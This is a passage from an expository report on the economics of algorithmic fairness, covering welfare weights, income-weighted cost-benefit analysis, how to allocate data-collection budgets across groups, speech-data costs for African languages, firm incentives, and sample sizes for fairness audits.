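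Liang and Lu proved that, for each of the usual constraints and each welfare function of this kind, the two approaches lead to different algorithms for some population, provided that people differ in which decision is best for them. The proof uses populations like the one above, so it does not show how often the results would differ in practice. If 80 per cent of both groups needed the treatment, both approaches could lead to treating everyone.

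Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, calculated which values of α make equal selection rates the best policy. In their model, each person has a baseline level of well-being, which is lower in the disadvantaged group, and selection raises it. The decision-maker selects the people whose selection adds most to W. In one scenario, 60 per cent of people are selected and the disadvantaged group gains somewhat less from selection. Equal selection rates are then optimal when α is 0.83. When α is 1, a common benchmark, the disadvantaged group should have the higher rate. Equal selection rates are therefore a fairly modest requirement when one group starts out worse off and nearly everyone benefits from selection.

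The conclusion changes if selection can do harm, as when a borrower who can't repay a mortgage is evicted. In Chen and colleagues' example of this, selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group. No value of α justifies selecting those people, so equal rates cannot be optimal if more than two-thirds of the whole population is selected.

The other common measures have a narrower role in their model. If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, equal false negative rates require selecting all the qualified people and nobody else, which is perfect accuracy. If there are fewer places, equal false negative rates correspond to a lower α than equal selection rates do. The share of selections that are correct is then almost automatically equal across groups, since nearly everyone selected is qualified. These results assume that the decision-maker can pick the qualified people in each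 group first, but real predictions are less reliable than that.

### Accurate predictions and separate thresholds

Since equal rates are the best outcome only in some circumstances, many economists would rather pursue welfare directly. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Gans, 2025) presents a version of this approach based on Rambachan and others (2020). Engineers first make the most accurate predictions they can from all available information, including group membership. The policy maker then gives each group a weight and selects the people with the highest weighted benefit until the places run out.

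This amounts to a separate threshold for each group. In the support programme, if the threshold for A is a 0.50 chance of need and B has a weight of 1.14, the threshold for B is 0.50/1.14, or 0.44. The lower threshold produces the same allocation as equal selection rates, but it follows from an explicit judgement about how much a placement in B is worth.

The approach can't do worse than a constrained algorithm by the policy maker's own standard, because with accurate predictions the policy maker could reproduce whatever the constrained algorithm selects. It can do better by finding stronger candidates within each group. Gans puts the improvement in accuracy at 5 to 30 per cent but cites no studies for that range, so the theory is better supported than the size of the gain.

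Gans also separates the gap in average predictions into real differences in base rates, errors in the recorded outcomes, and errors in the model's estimates. Better data and modelling can reduce both kinds of error, and thresholds can compensate for real differences. A constraint that equalises predictions removes the whole gap without showing how much of it came from errors.

The argument assumes that whoever sets the thresholds wants to maximise social welfare. A lender that cares only about profit would give every group the same weight. Gans accepts that the approach may require more regulation of the people who use predictions.

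### Contestable values, power and rights

Welfare calculations need figures that nobody can observe directly. The support programme's switching value for α was 0.57, assuming that members of B were 80 per cent as well off as members of A. If the true figure were 90 per cent, the switching value would be 1.2, and a policy maker with an α of 1 would not reallocate the places. An auditor can check selection rates from case files but cannot check these assumptions in the same way.

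Officials who skip this calculation still weight the groups implicitly. Hu and Chen proved that for any set of decisions a trained model makes, some set of welfare weights makes those decisions optimal. In the support programme, giving 70 places to A and 30 to B is optimal only if a correct placement in B is worth at most 1.14 times as much as one in A. Giving 60 to A and 40 to B implies that it is worth between 1.14 and 10 times as much. Officials who find it hard to choose a weight in advance may find it easier to say whether they would defend the one their current system implies.

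Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use implied weights as a measure of power because the weights indicate whose interests the decisions serve. They argue that too little of the debate about fairness concerns who chooses the algorithm's objective. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired everyone who would be profitable, it would pass the usual tests by definition, however unequal the resulting incomes. The tests rely on the owner's idea of merit, cover only treatment within the algorithm, and leave out inequality within groups. A benefits agency might aim to recover as much overpaid money as possible, while claimants care about keeping a steady income, and equalising error rates would not change the agency's objective.

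Another objection is that people may have a right to equal treatment, whatever its effect on total welfare. If a fairness constraint is meant to improve people's lives, the diabetes example is a strong reason to drop it. But some people think it is wrong in itself to treat patients differently because of ethnicity, or fear that doing so reinforces false beliefs about biological differences. They may accept some loss of health to avoid this. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues regard both positions as defensible, but want those who impose a constraint to acknowledge the harm it causes.

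The rights argument supports some constraints better than others. A claimant investigated because of their ethnicity still has a personal complaint even if investigators' time was well spent. It is less clear whose right equal screening rates would protect, since the policy denies some Asian patients a useful test in order to equalise a statistic about their group.

Policy makers must also decide whether a right can ever be outweighed. Liang and Lu suggest a general formula that subtracts a penalty for unfairness from the value of accurate decisions. An infinite penalty makes fairness an absolute requirement, while a finite one lets a large enough gain justify some unfairness. A policy maker who uses a finite penalty must choose its size, which is as contestable as choosing α.

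### Income weights in public cost-benefit analysis

Governments that weight gains and losses usually do so by income:

weight = (reference income ÷ group income)^elasticity

The reference income is normally the national median. The elasticity measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as their income rises. For a group on half the reference income, an elasticity of 1.4 gives a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6.

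The formula has the same form as the weights in alpha fairness, but it is usually justified differently, as a correction for the fact that a pound matters more to a poor person. It counts everyone's well-being equally, so a policy maker who also wanted to favour people with low well-being would need a further weight.

| Elasticity | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median income |
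|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |

The current British guidance, *The Green Book 2026*, uses an elasticity of 1.3 and adjusts incomes for household size. Weighting is optional, but officials who use it must also show the unweighted results. In the earlier example of a wrongly stopped £500 payment, the loss to a claimant on half the median income would count as about £1,230. If taxpayers have a weight of 1, the net social loss is about £730.

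The choice of elasticity is open to dispute even within the Treasury. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 when comparing present and future benefits, but also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. MHCLG, the housing ministry, considers weights most relevant to policies that mainly benefit people on low incomes. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, published in May 2026, reviews a method for using these weights in transport projects.

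In 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations. The revision let US agencies weight costs and benefits by income, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes. One peer reviewer of the draft had urged the office to drop the weights, arguing that cost-benefit analysis should remain a test of efficiency. The revised guide applied to proposed rules from March 2024. President Trump ordered its withdrawal, and the office reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, restored the 1992 version of the companion guide for federal programmes that April.

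Weights can reverse the result of an analysis. In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, a report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Acland (2025) examined a proposed American rule on testing talc products. The costs fell on poorer consumers than the benefits did, so the average weight was 1.96 on costs and 1.40 on benefits. With those weights, a benefit of $10 million would count as $14 million, and a cost of $9 million would count as $17.6 million. For a rule protecting workers from heat, weighting raised the ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29, because the workers were not especially poor.

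A third example was a rule to raise pay for teachers in Head Start, a programme for young children from low-income families. Without weights, the benefits were $1.18 billion and the costs to taxpayers $1.89 billion. With the published weights of 0.713 for teachers and 0.509 for taxpayers, the benefits would be $0.84 billion and the costs $0.96 billion, so the rule would fall slightly short of breaking even, although Acland reports that it does break even with weighting. Neither version includes any benefit to the children, whose households had a weight above 4.

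Acland recommends limiting weights to between 0.2 and 5, so that effects on very poor people don't dominate the total. He calls these limits arbitrary and thinks it matters more that analysts agree to use the same ones. For a fairness project whose main beneficiaries are very poor, the upper limit could determine whether the benefits exceed the costs.

### Disadvantages that income does not measure

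Acland had expected Head Start teachers to be poorer than average, but many live with someone who earns much more. Members of a group that suffers more algorithmic errors may also have ordinary or high incomes. If a false match by police software led to the wrongful arrest of a Black woman earning twice the median, the British formula would give her lost wages a weight of 0.41. That weight is correct for her income but does not adjust for her higher risk of being misidentified.

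People on the same income can also have different needs. A disabled person may have to spend more to reach the same standard of living, and adjusting for household size does not account for that. Analysts can easily overlook household size too. Acland calculates that Hispanic Americans live in households with 0.85 more members on average than other Americans, so weights based on unadjusted household income would be too low for them.

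A single weight for a whole group can be too low for its poorest members. Suppose half of a group's members have half the national median income and the other half have 1.5 times the median. A weight based on the group's average income is 1, but the average of the members' individual weights is about 1.5. An agency with individual income records should calculate a weight for each person.

Many harms from algorithmic errors are not losses of income. A late diagnosis or a night in a cell is no less serious for someone with a good salary, so an income weight is the wrong adjustment when analysts measure these harms in years of healthy life or days detained. *The Green Book 2026* has no formula for weighting ethnicity, disability or other characteristics protected by equality law. Its guidance is to show the effects on those groups separately, and public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality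 in any case. A department assessing a fairer algorithm would therefore give ministers both the weighted total and the number of errors avoided in each group.

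## Models of how much data to collect, and from whom

A policy maker who has chosen a weight for each group can also use the weights to decide whose data to buy. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, set this out as a budget problem with four ingredients:

- a total budget, B;
- the cost of one more record from each group, c;
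- a learning curve for each group, M, which gives the model's performance for that group at any given amount of data;
- a weight for each group, a, which states how much better performance for that group is worth.

The task is to choose the number of records from each group, n, so as to

maximise a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … while keeping c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … within B

The solution is to spend each extra pound on data from the group where it yields the largest weighted gain, until the budget runs out. Learning curves usually flatten, so each purchase from a group makes the next purchase from that group less valuable, until another group offers a better return. At the best allocation, an extra pound would yield the same weighted gain for every group that receives money, and no more for any other group.

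Suppose a model's excess error for a group, meaning the error that more data could remove, is 1/√n, where n is the group's number of records. Group A has 10,000 records and makes up 95 per cent of the people the model serves. Group B has 400 records and makes up 5 per cent. Their excess errors are 1 and 5 percentage points. Each added record lowers a group's error by about 1/(2n^1.5), so one more record lowers B's error about 125 times as much as one more record lowers A's. Group B has one nineteenth as many people, so if errors count equally for everyone, a B record is worth about 6.6 times (125/19) as much as an A record. The agency should prefer B records as long as they cost less than about 6.6 times as much as A records.

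This advantage shrinks quickly as B's data grow.

| Records from B | B's excess error (points) | Fall from the next 100 records (points) | Highest price worth paying, as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.0 | 0.53 | 6.6 |
| 800 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 1,400 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 3,600 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

If all records cost the same, the agency should favour B until it has about 1,400 B records. If B's records cost three times as much as A's, it should stop favouring B at about 680. Giving B's members double weight would raise the threshold to about 2,200 when prices are equal. Simple rules can give numbers far from these. With 10,000 A records, a dataset that matched the population would have 526 B records, and a balanced one would have 10,000.

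The rule divides a budget but doesn't show how large the budget should be. Suppose the model assesses 5,000 members of B a year and each record costs £10. Going from 400 to 1,400 records costs £10,000 and prevents about 116 errors a year, or £86 per error in the first year. The next 1,000 records prevent 32 more errors a year, at about £317 each. If avoiding an error is worth £200 and the agency counts one year's benefits, it should stop at about 1,360 records, where the cost of avoiding one more error reaches £200, even though the average cost per error is still well below that.

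### Why equal or representative samples can be wasteful

Data about one group often improve a model's predictions for other groups. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 1 everywhere except in country 3, where it costs 2. Each image helps the model in the other countries 30 per cent as much as a typical local image would. Country 2's own images are half as informative as usual.

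| How the budget is divided | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to land area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Always from the country with the worst performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Largest gain per unit of money | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

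The last option buys 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the others. Country 2 still does better than with equal numbers, because skipping country 3's expensive images leaves enough money for 200 more images in total. But country 3 does worse, and the gap between the best and worst countries grows from 2.8 to 8.2. Maximising average performance therefore does not by itself ensure fairness.

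To narrow the gap without rewarding levelling down, Cai and colleagues suggest adding up the logarithms of performance, which is the proportional fairness formula again.

### Estimating the curves while collecting

An agency rarely knows its learning curves in advance. Tae and Whang (2021), in *Slice Tuner*, offered an early way to estimate them and divide a budget at the same time. Their system splits the data into slices, such as customers in each region, and works as follows:

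1. It trains the model on samples of different sizes and records the prediction error on each slice.
2. It fits a curve of the form b × n^(−a) to each slice's errors. The 1/√n curve above is the case where b is 1 and a is 0.5.
3. It calculates which purchase best balances a low average error against a small average difference between each slice's error and the overall error.
4. After the agency buys a batch of data, it estimates the curves again and repeats the calculation.

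In a small example from the paper, two slices of equal size have errors of 5 and 3, but only the first has a steep curve. Buying data for that slice alone cuts its error to 2, and the slices' average difference from the overall error falls from 1 to 0.5. Buying equal amounts for both would have wasted money on the second slice, whose curve is flat. In tests on real datasets, the system achieved lower and more even errors than spending the same money on equal amounts of data for each slice or on making the slices equal in size. One of the datasets used face images bought through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

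The curves are least reliable for the smallest groups, for which more data may matter most. Estimating the curves repeatedly helps, and the calculation depends more on comparing slopes than on predicting exact errors. Cai and colleagues' algorithm estimates only how much the next batch would help, by fitting a line to the last five results. They proved that always buying the best next batch is optimal when curves flatten steadily and one group's data do not change the value of another's. In simulations with two to ten groups, this strategy also came very close to the optimum when groups' data did interact.

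Other adaptive methods always buy data for the group with the worst performance. Cai and colleagues tested this rule on simulated genetic risk scores, which estimate a person's chance of disease from their DNA. They measured performance as the average value, per group member, of using the score to choose whom to treat. Raising the number of training pairs from 500 to 5,000 increased this value from 0.16 to 0.45 for people of European descent and from 1.69 to 2.31 for people of African descent. The rule spent the whole budget on the European group, even after further records had almost stopped helping. The researchers had chosen simulation settings that favoured the African group, so the figures are not evidence about real genetics, but they show that the worst-performing group may not gain the most from more data.

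Sometimes the available sources cannot supply the mix the agency wants. *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms* (Niss, Sun and Tewari, 2022) presents ways to detect this with few samples. With two groups, the mix is achievable if and only if one source has at least the desired share of the minority and another has at most that share. If 10 per cent of pupils at one school and 20 per cent at another belong to a minority, no mixture of random samples from the two will produce a dataset that is 30 per cent minority. An agency that learns this early can look for a third school before spending much.

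Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026), in *FairBED*, add fairness to Bayesian experimental design, a method that chooses the observations likely to be most informative. One version of their score for a plan of data collection is:

expected information about the outcome − β × expected information about the link between outcome and group

A higher β gives more weight to fairness. One test used American census data, with people grouped by sex and an income above $50,000 as the outcome. Each method selected 400 people whose outcomes would be revealed. The direct effect in the table below is the average change in a person's predicted chance of a high income when only their recorded sex changes.

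| How the 400 people were chosen | Accuracy | Direct effect of sex (points) | Gap in average predictions between sexes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9% | 5.9 | 24.4 |
| Cases the model was least sure of | 84.1% | 8.6 | 18.1 |
| FairBED, β = 1 | 80.1% | 4.2 | 23.0 |
| FairBED, β = 10 | 74.1% | 3.3 | 17.1 |

With the strong penalty, the direct effect was a little over half its level under random choice, but accuracy fell by almost nine points. Choosing the least certain cases gave nearly as small a gap in average predictions and ten points more accuracy, but the largest direct effect. So the choice of method again depends on the fairness measure. At equal accuracy, FairBED reduced the direct effect by up to 26 per cent compared with random choice.

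Unlike the budget model, FairBED leaves prices out of its score and is designed to stop a model from learning a link with group membership. Doing so may not make the model more accurate for a small group. Like reweighting, FairBED is easier to justify when that link is an artefact than when it is real.

### What an hour of speech costs

Speech recognition works much worse in most African languages than in English, largely because there are few recordings to train on. In *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) describe collecting about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages from some 4,700 speakers, and list what they paid.

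| Item | Payment |
|---|---|
| Recording, per hour that passed checks | $16 |
| Transcription, per hour | $38 |
| Review of transcripts, per hour | $27 |
| Writing or translating one sentence to be read aloud | $0.08 |
| Recruiting one Maasai or Somali speaker who completed an hour | About $5 |
| Hiring a venue, per day | $23 to $38 |

If the transcription and review rates are for an hour of speech, a finished hour costs $81 before recruitment, travel, software and management, and recording is only a fifth of that. Recording was also the smaller expense for *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation dataset for Nigerian languages. Its creators paid more than 250 speakers $15 each for about 250 sentences, at least $3,750 in total, but spent over $11,000 on translation at $0.50 a sentence. A budget based on the price of recordings alone would be much too small.

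Collecting speech also takes speakers' time. In pilot trials for the Kenyan project, an hour of usable read speech required 800 to 1,000 sentences, while an hour of raw recording contained about 350. The $16 therefore covered more than two hours of recording.

Prices from one language may not apply to another. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) timed ten native speakers as they corrected machine transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali that few people write. One hour of speech took 30 hours of work in laboratory conditions and 36 in the field. At the laboratory rate, 50 hours of speech would take 1,500 hours to correct, close to a year's work for one person. If Kenyan transcribers had worked at that rate, $38 per hour of speech would have paid them less than $1.30 per hour of work.

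### What the extra hours buy

Wanzare and colleagues do not report how much their data improved speech recognition. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) measured how error rates changed with the amount of training data for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They trained Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech model, further on up to 1,400 hours of speech and tested each version on the same 1,000 recordings. The table combines their error rates with the Kenyan cost of $81 an hour, so the dollar figures are only illustrative.

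| Hours of training data | Words wrong | Cost of the added hours | Cost per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | | |
| 50 | 12.5% | $4,050 | $130 |
| 100 | 10.9% | $4,050 | $2,500 |
| 200 | 9.8% | $8,100 | $7,500 |
| 500 | 8.2% | $24,300 | $15,400 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | $40,500 | $69,000 |
| 1,400 | 7.1% | $32,400 | $64,000 |

Each point of error removed by the last 400 hours of data cost about 500 times as much as each point removed by the first 50 hours. Buying very little data was useless by this measure, since one hour raised the error rate to 47.6 per cent. From 50 hours up, the formula 5.9 + 47/√hours matches every result to within 0.7 points, so the square-root curve in the invented example is a reasonable approximation here. The 5.9 is roughly the error that would remain no matter how much more data of the same kind the researchers added.

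At these prices, 1,400 hours would cost about $113,000. A funder could spend it all on one language and reach an error rate of 7 per cent. If other languages had the same curve, the funder could instead buy 200 hours for each of seven languages and bring them all to about 10 per cent.

Other languages do not reliably have the same curve. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports tests on 13 languages in which Whisper also improved fastest below 50 hours of data. But it still got more than 30 per cent of words wrong in Ewe after 100 hours, and 37 per cent in Bemba. Even for Kinyarwanda, the error rate at 200 hours was 32 per cent, more than three times the figure in the study by Akera and colleagues, who used unusually clean recordings. A funder should therefore measure the curve with a small batch of its own data before making a large purchase.

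### When more records do not help

More records reduce only the excess error. They cannot correct label bias, because new records collected in the same way repeat the same mistakes.

Poor labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Akera and colleagues trained Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and examined 2,187 test recordings in which it got at least 40 per cent of the words wrong. In 39 per cent of these, the human transcript used as the correct answer was noisy or unclear. They recommend aiming first for 50 to 200 hours of data, then improving the quality of existing data.

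More records are also of little use when the inputs reveal too little about each person. In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lender with 13 applicants and $2,000, enough for five $400 loans. Five applicants have credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no credit history. A loan is worth $1,000 for half of them and nothing for the rest, but the lender can't tell which is which. Because a loan to someone in this group is worth only $500 on average, all five loans go to the people with credit histories, for a total of $3,750.

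Collecting thousands more past records of people without credit histories would only confirm the $500 average. But for $50 each, the lender can check whether the eight applicants pay their bills on time. It spends $400 on checks, expects to find four good applicants and lends them the remaining $1,600, for a total value of $4,000. People without credit histories now get four loans instead of none, while the five applicants with histories now get none, so better information can move a resource between groups as well as increase its total value.

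Finally, the new data may come from people unlike those the model will serve. Wanzare and colleagues wanted at least 15 per cent of speakers in each of five age bands, three of which covered people aged 40 and over, but only about 9 per cent of the speakers whose age they recorded were over 40. Nearly two-thirds of all speakers had been to college or university, and the recording app did not work reliably on older, cheaper phones. Although agriculture was the largest topic, a farming advice line trained on these recordings might still be poor at recognising the speech of older farmers with little schooling, and another thousand hours of recordings from students would do little to improve it.

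An agency should not collect more data on some groups, even if the model would improve. Cai and colleagues (2022) give records of people's contact with the police as an example, and they also exclude cases where privacy matters more than performance.

### Firms' incentives to buy data

The budget model assumes a buyer who cares about every group. Elzayn and Fish (2019), in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, asked what a firm would do if it cared only about profit. In their model, customers are less likely to use a service that makes more errors for their group, and the firm trains a separate model for each group. With the 1/√n learning curve, a monopolist chooses an excess error for each group that is proportional to

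(cost of data ÷ (number of customers × their sensitivity to errors))^(1/3)

If A has 19 times as many customers as B and the groups are otherwise alike, B's excess error will be 19^(1/3), or about 2.7, times A's. The population-weighted budget rule gave the same ratio, so a gap of this size does not prove that a firm is neglecting a group. The firm's ratio differs from the rule's when sales poorly reflect harm. If B's customers were half as likely to leave over errors, perhaps because they had no alternative, the firm's ratio would rise to about 3.4 even though the errors hurt them just as much.

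Competition may not help. In a version with two firms whose shares of customers depend on their relative accuracy, group B's excess error is 19^(1/2), or 4.4, times group A's. Group size stops mattering only if every customer moves to whichever firm is even slightly more accurate, which Elzayn and Fish consider extremely unrealistic.

They also compare two kinds of regulation. One requires similar errors for all groups, and the other sets a maximum error for every group. Applied to the monopolist in this example, with A's original excess error set at 1, their model gives these results:

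| Rule | A's excess error | B's excess error | Records bought, compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.00 | 2.67 | |
| Equal errors | 1.24 | 1.24 | 14% more |
| Maximum of 1.24 for each group | 1.00 | 1.24 | 45% more |

Under the equal-error rule, the firm buys more data for B but less for A, so A's customers get worse service. Under a maximum error, the firm pays the full cost and nobody's service gets worse, but a regulator that sets the maximum too low will make the service unprofitable. The model assumes that firm and customer both want accurate predictions. Elzayn and Fish note that this is not always true in lending, insurance or facial recognition.

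Fairness rules that constrain decisions rather than errors can weaken a firm's incentive to improve its data and models. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues consider a lender that must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in both groups. They assume its algorithm predicts creditworthiness less accurately for the protected group. To comply, the lender must accept riskier applicants from that group or turn away safer ones from the other. Improving accuracy is then less profitable than under a single threshold for everyone, so the lender spends less on data and modelling.

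A less accurate algorithm makes the lender more cautious towards everybody. When bad loans are very costly, the lender may approve fewer people in both groups than under a single threshold. Creditworthy applicants in the two groups then have equal approval rates, but the protected group is worse off than before the rule. Fu and colleagues found that the lender still invested less when they assumed that past approvals improve future accuracy, and also when they assumed that the rule makes the protected group as creditworthy as the other.

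This is a theoretical result about firms that maximise profit, and it does not show how often real lenders behave this way. It suggests that a regulator should watch total approvals and spending on data as well as the gap between groups. A lender can meet an approval rule by moving its thresholds, but a firm whose errors exceed a fixed maximum has to improve its predictions.

### When a market can bear the cost of balance

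A regulator or data marketplace could instead require datasets on sale to be balanced. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) models sellers who decide how much data to produce. Without this requirement, they produce more for groups whose data are valuable and cheap to collect. With the square-root curve, the amount is proportional to (value ÷ cost)^(2/3), so a group with a nineteenth of the value and the same collection cost gets 14 per cent as many records.

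If the marketplace accepts only datasets with a fixed share from each group, production in a small market can become unprofitable, so sellers supply nothing. The group the rule was meant to help then loses whatever data it had before. This can happen under any set of target shares if one group's data cost far more than they earn. In this model, if sellers already produce some data for every group, requiring equal shares never stops production, but any other set of shares can.

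The rule is easier to afford in a large market. Revenue rises in line with the market's value, while spending on data rises more slowly because returns diminish. With the square-root curve, an eightfold increase in value leads to only a fourfold increase in data spending. As the value of even one group's data keeps growing, the share of earnings that sellers and the marketplace lose under the rule approaches zero, and buyers end up at least as well off as they would without it. The loss in dollars need not fall.

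Chaintreau and colleagues regard their rule as naive because it requires each seller's dataset to be balanced on its own. A seller with good contacts among Maasai speakers could not specialise in Maasai, even if the marketplace's combined data would be balanced. They also assume that data from one group never help another, which probably overstates the cost. Where the market is too small to sustain a balance rule, someone can pay for the missing data directly, as the Gates Foundation did for the Kenyan recordings.

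## How much evidence it takes to verify fairness

An agency needs data to train a model and more data to check whether the finished model is fair. The verification cost is the amount of data needed to show reliably that a model meets a fairness requirement. It is separate from the price of fairness, which is the performance lost by meeting the requirement. A requirement that barely reduces performance can still take a great deal of data to check.

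Suppose a model makes errors about 10 per cent of group A and 15 per cent of group B. An auditor who doesn't know this checks a random sample from each group. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call the power of the test, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when none exists. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this problem. With equal samples it becomes:

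people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance in A + variance in B) ÷ (gap − tolerated gap)²

If an algorithm's error rate is 10 per cent in group A and 15 per cent in group B, an auditor who tolerates no gap needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The variance in each group is the error rate times one minus the error rate, which is 0.09 in A and 0.1275 in B. The sample size is the sum of these variances, multiplied by (1.96 + 0.84)² and divided by the square of the 0.05 gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection.

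If B makes up 2 per cent of the population and the auditor can't sample its members directly, a random sample must have about 34,000 people to include 680 of them. Fewer than 680 would be enough, however, because such a large sample would estimate A's error rate almost exactly. The formula for unequal groups gives a total of about 20,300 people, including 406 from B. If demographic data identified B's members in advance, the auditor would need fewer than 1,400 people in total.

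These figures assume that everyone counts towards the error rate. A false negative rate is calculated only from people who have the outcome the model is meant to detect. If they make up 20 per cent of each group, the auditor needs five times as many people, or 3,400 per group, to distinguish false negative rates of 10 and 15 per cent.

Singh and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of measure matters with a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. They compare white and Black people.

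| Measure | Gap (points) | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a high income | 9 | 855 |
| Share of high earners correctly identified | 11 | 1,379 |
| Share of high-income predictions that are correct | 6 | 4,364 |
| Share of lower earners correctly identified | 3 | 6,540 |
| Share of lower-income predictions that are correct | 0.3 | 846,671 |

The last figure is so large because the gap is only 0.3 points. Few agencies would pay to detect a gap that small, so an auditor should first decide how large a gap would matter.

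### Failing to find a gap

The auditor assumes that the model is fair unless the data show otherwise. With 300 people per group, the test would detect the five-point gap only 46 per cent of the time, so an agency with little data would probably pass despite the gap.

Singh and colleagues consider this test suitable for outside auditors, who want to establish that a model is unfair. An agency's own reviewers may prefer the reverse, failing the model unless the data show that its gap is within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points. If both groups have an error rate of 10 per cent, the reviewers need about 570 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing the model. If group B's rate is instead 13 per cent, still within the tolerance, they need about 4,000 per group.

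### Why averages are cheaper to check than extremes

In *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that choose among several policies, such as ways of ordering a queue. They define the implementation cost as the smallest number of observations that gives the organisation a set chance, say 95 per cent, of picking the best policy that meets its fairness requirement. This is a broad version of the verification cost, because it also includes the data needed to rank the policies by performance.

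Suppose two groups of callers have the same pattern of waiting times, except that every wait in group B is two minutes longer. The gap is two minutes whether the manager compares average waits, 90th percentiles (the wait that one caller in ten exceeds) or averages of the longest tenth of waits. If the manager applies the same tolerance to each measure, the same policies are therefore allowed under all three, and the price of fairness is the same.

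These measures still need different amounts of data. Every call helps to estimate the average, but the precision of an estimated 90th percentile depends on how many calls fall near that point. The average of the longest tenth depends on a small number of calls, whose lengths also vary the most. Liu and colleagues' formulas imply the following amounts for two standard distributions, relative to comparing averages.

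| Measure compared | Bell-shaped waits | Waits with a long tail (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 8 |
| Average of the longest tenth | 3.7 | 48 |

In the researchers' own simulation with long-tailed waits, the total data required rose less steeply. The longest-tenth measure needed a little more than three times as much data as the measure based on the average. The increase was probably smaller because part of the data is used to rank the policies, whichever fairness measure applies.

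Many organisations compare groups by the share of customers who wait longer than some limit, rather than by average wait. If waiting times are normally distributed, detecting the same underlying difference this way takes 1.6 times as much data when half of customers exceed the limit, and 14 times as much when only 1 per cent do.

### Halving the distance quadruples the data

Liu and colleagues also proved how the required budget depends on the tolerance:

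budget ≈ log(1/δ) ÷ (C × (tolerance − critical tolerance)²)

The critical tolerance is a tolerance at which the best permitted policy changes, for instance because the current best one no longer meets the requirement. δ is the accepted chance of picking the wrong policy, and C is larger when the measure is easier to estimate. The distance is squared because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Detecting a distance half as large requires halving the error, which takes four times as much data.

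The auditor's formula contains the same square. In the example with error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, showing that the gap exceeds the tolerance takes these numbers of people:

| Tolerated gap (points) | Distance from the true gap (points) | People per group | Random sample if B is 2% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 680 | 20,300 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2,700 | 81,000 |
| 3.75 | 1.25 | 10,900 | 325,000 |

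Greater certainty adds comparatively little to the budget. Under the formula of Liu and colleagues, reducing the chance of a wrong choice from 5 to 1 per cent raises the budget by about half. The formula is an approximation for tolerances near the critical one. For measures other than averages, it also depends on an assumption about how quickly mistakes become rarer as data accumulate.

In one simulation with 12 policies, the best permitted policy had a gap of 0.095. With a tolerance of 0.1025, the two best sampling methods identified this policy more than 70 per cent of the time after 10,000 observations. With a tolerance of 0.098, no method did. The same policy was best in both cases, so the stricter tolerance did not reduce performance, but the formula implies that it required about six times as much data.

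### A call centre and an emergency department

For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues simulated a call centre with 11 servers and two groups of customers, who could hang up if they waited too long. They compared 12 policies, each of which set how to order the queue and how congested it had to be before that order took effect. They counted a policy as fair if the average of the longest tenth of waits differed between the groups by at most 184 seconds.

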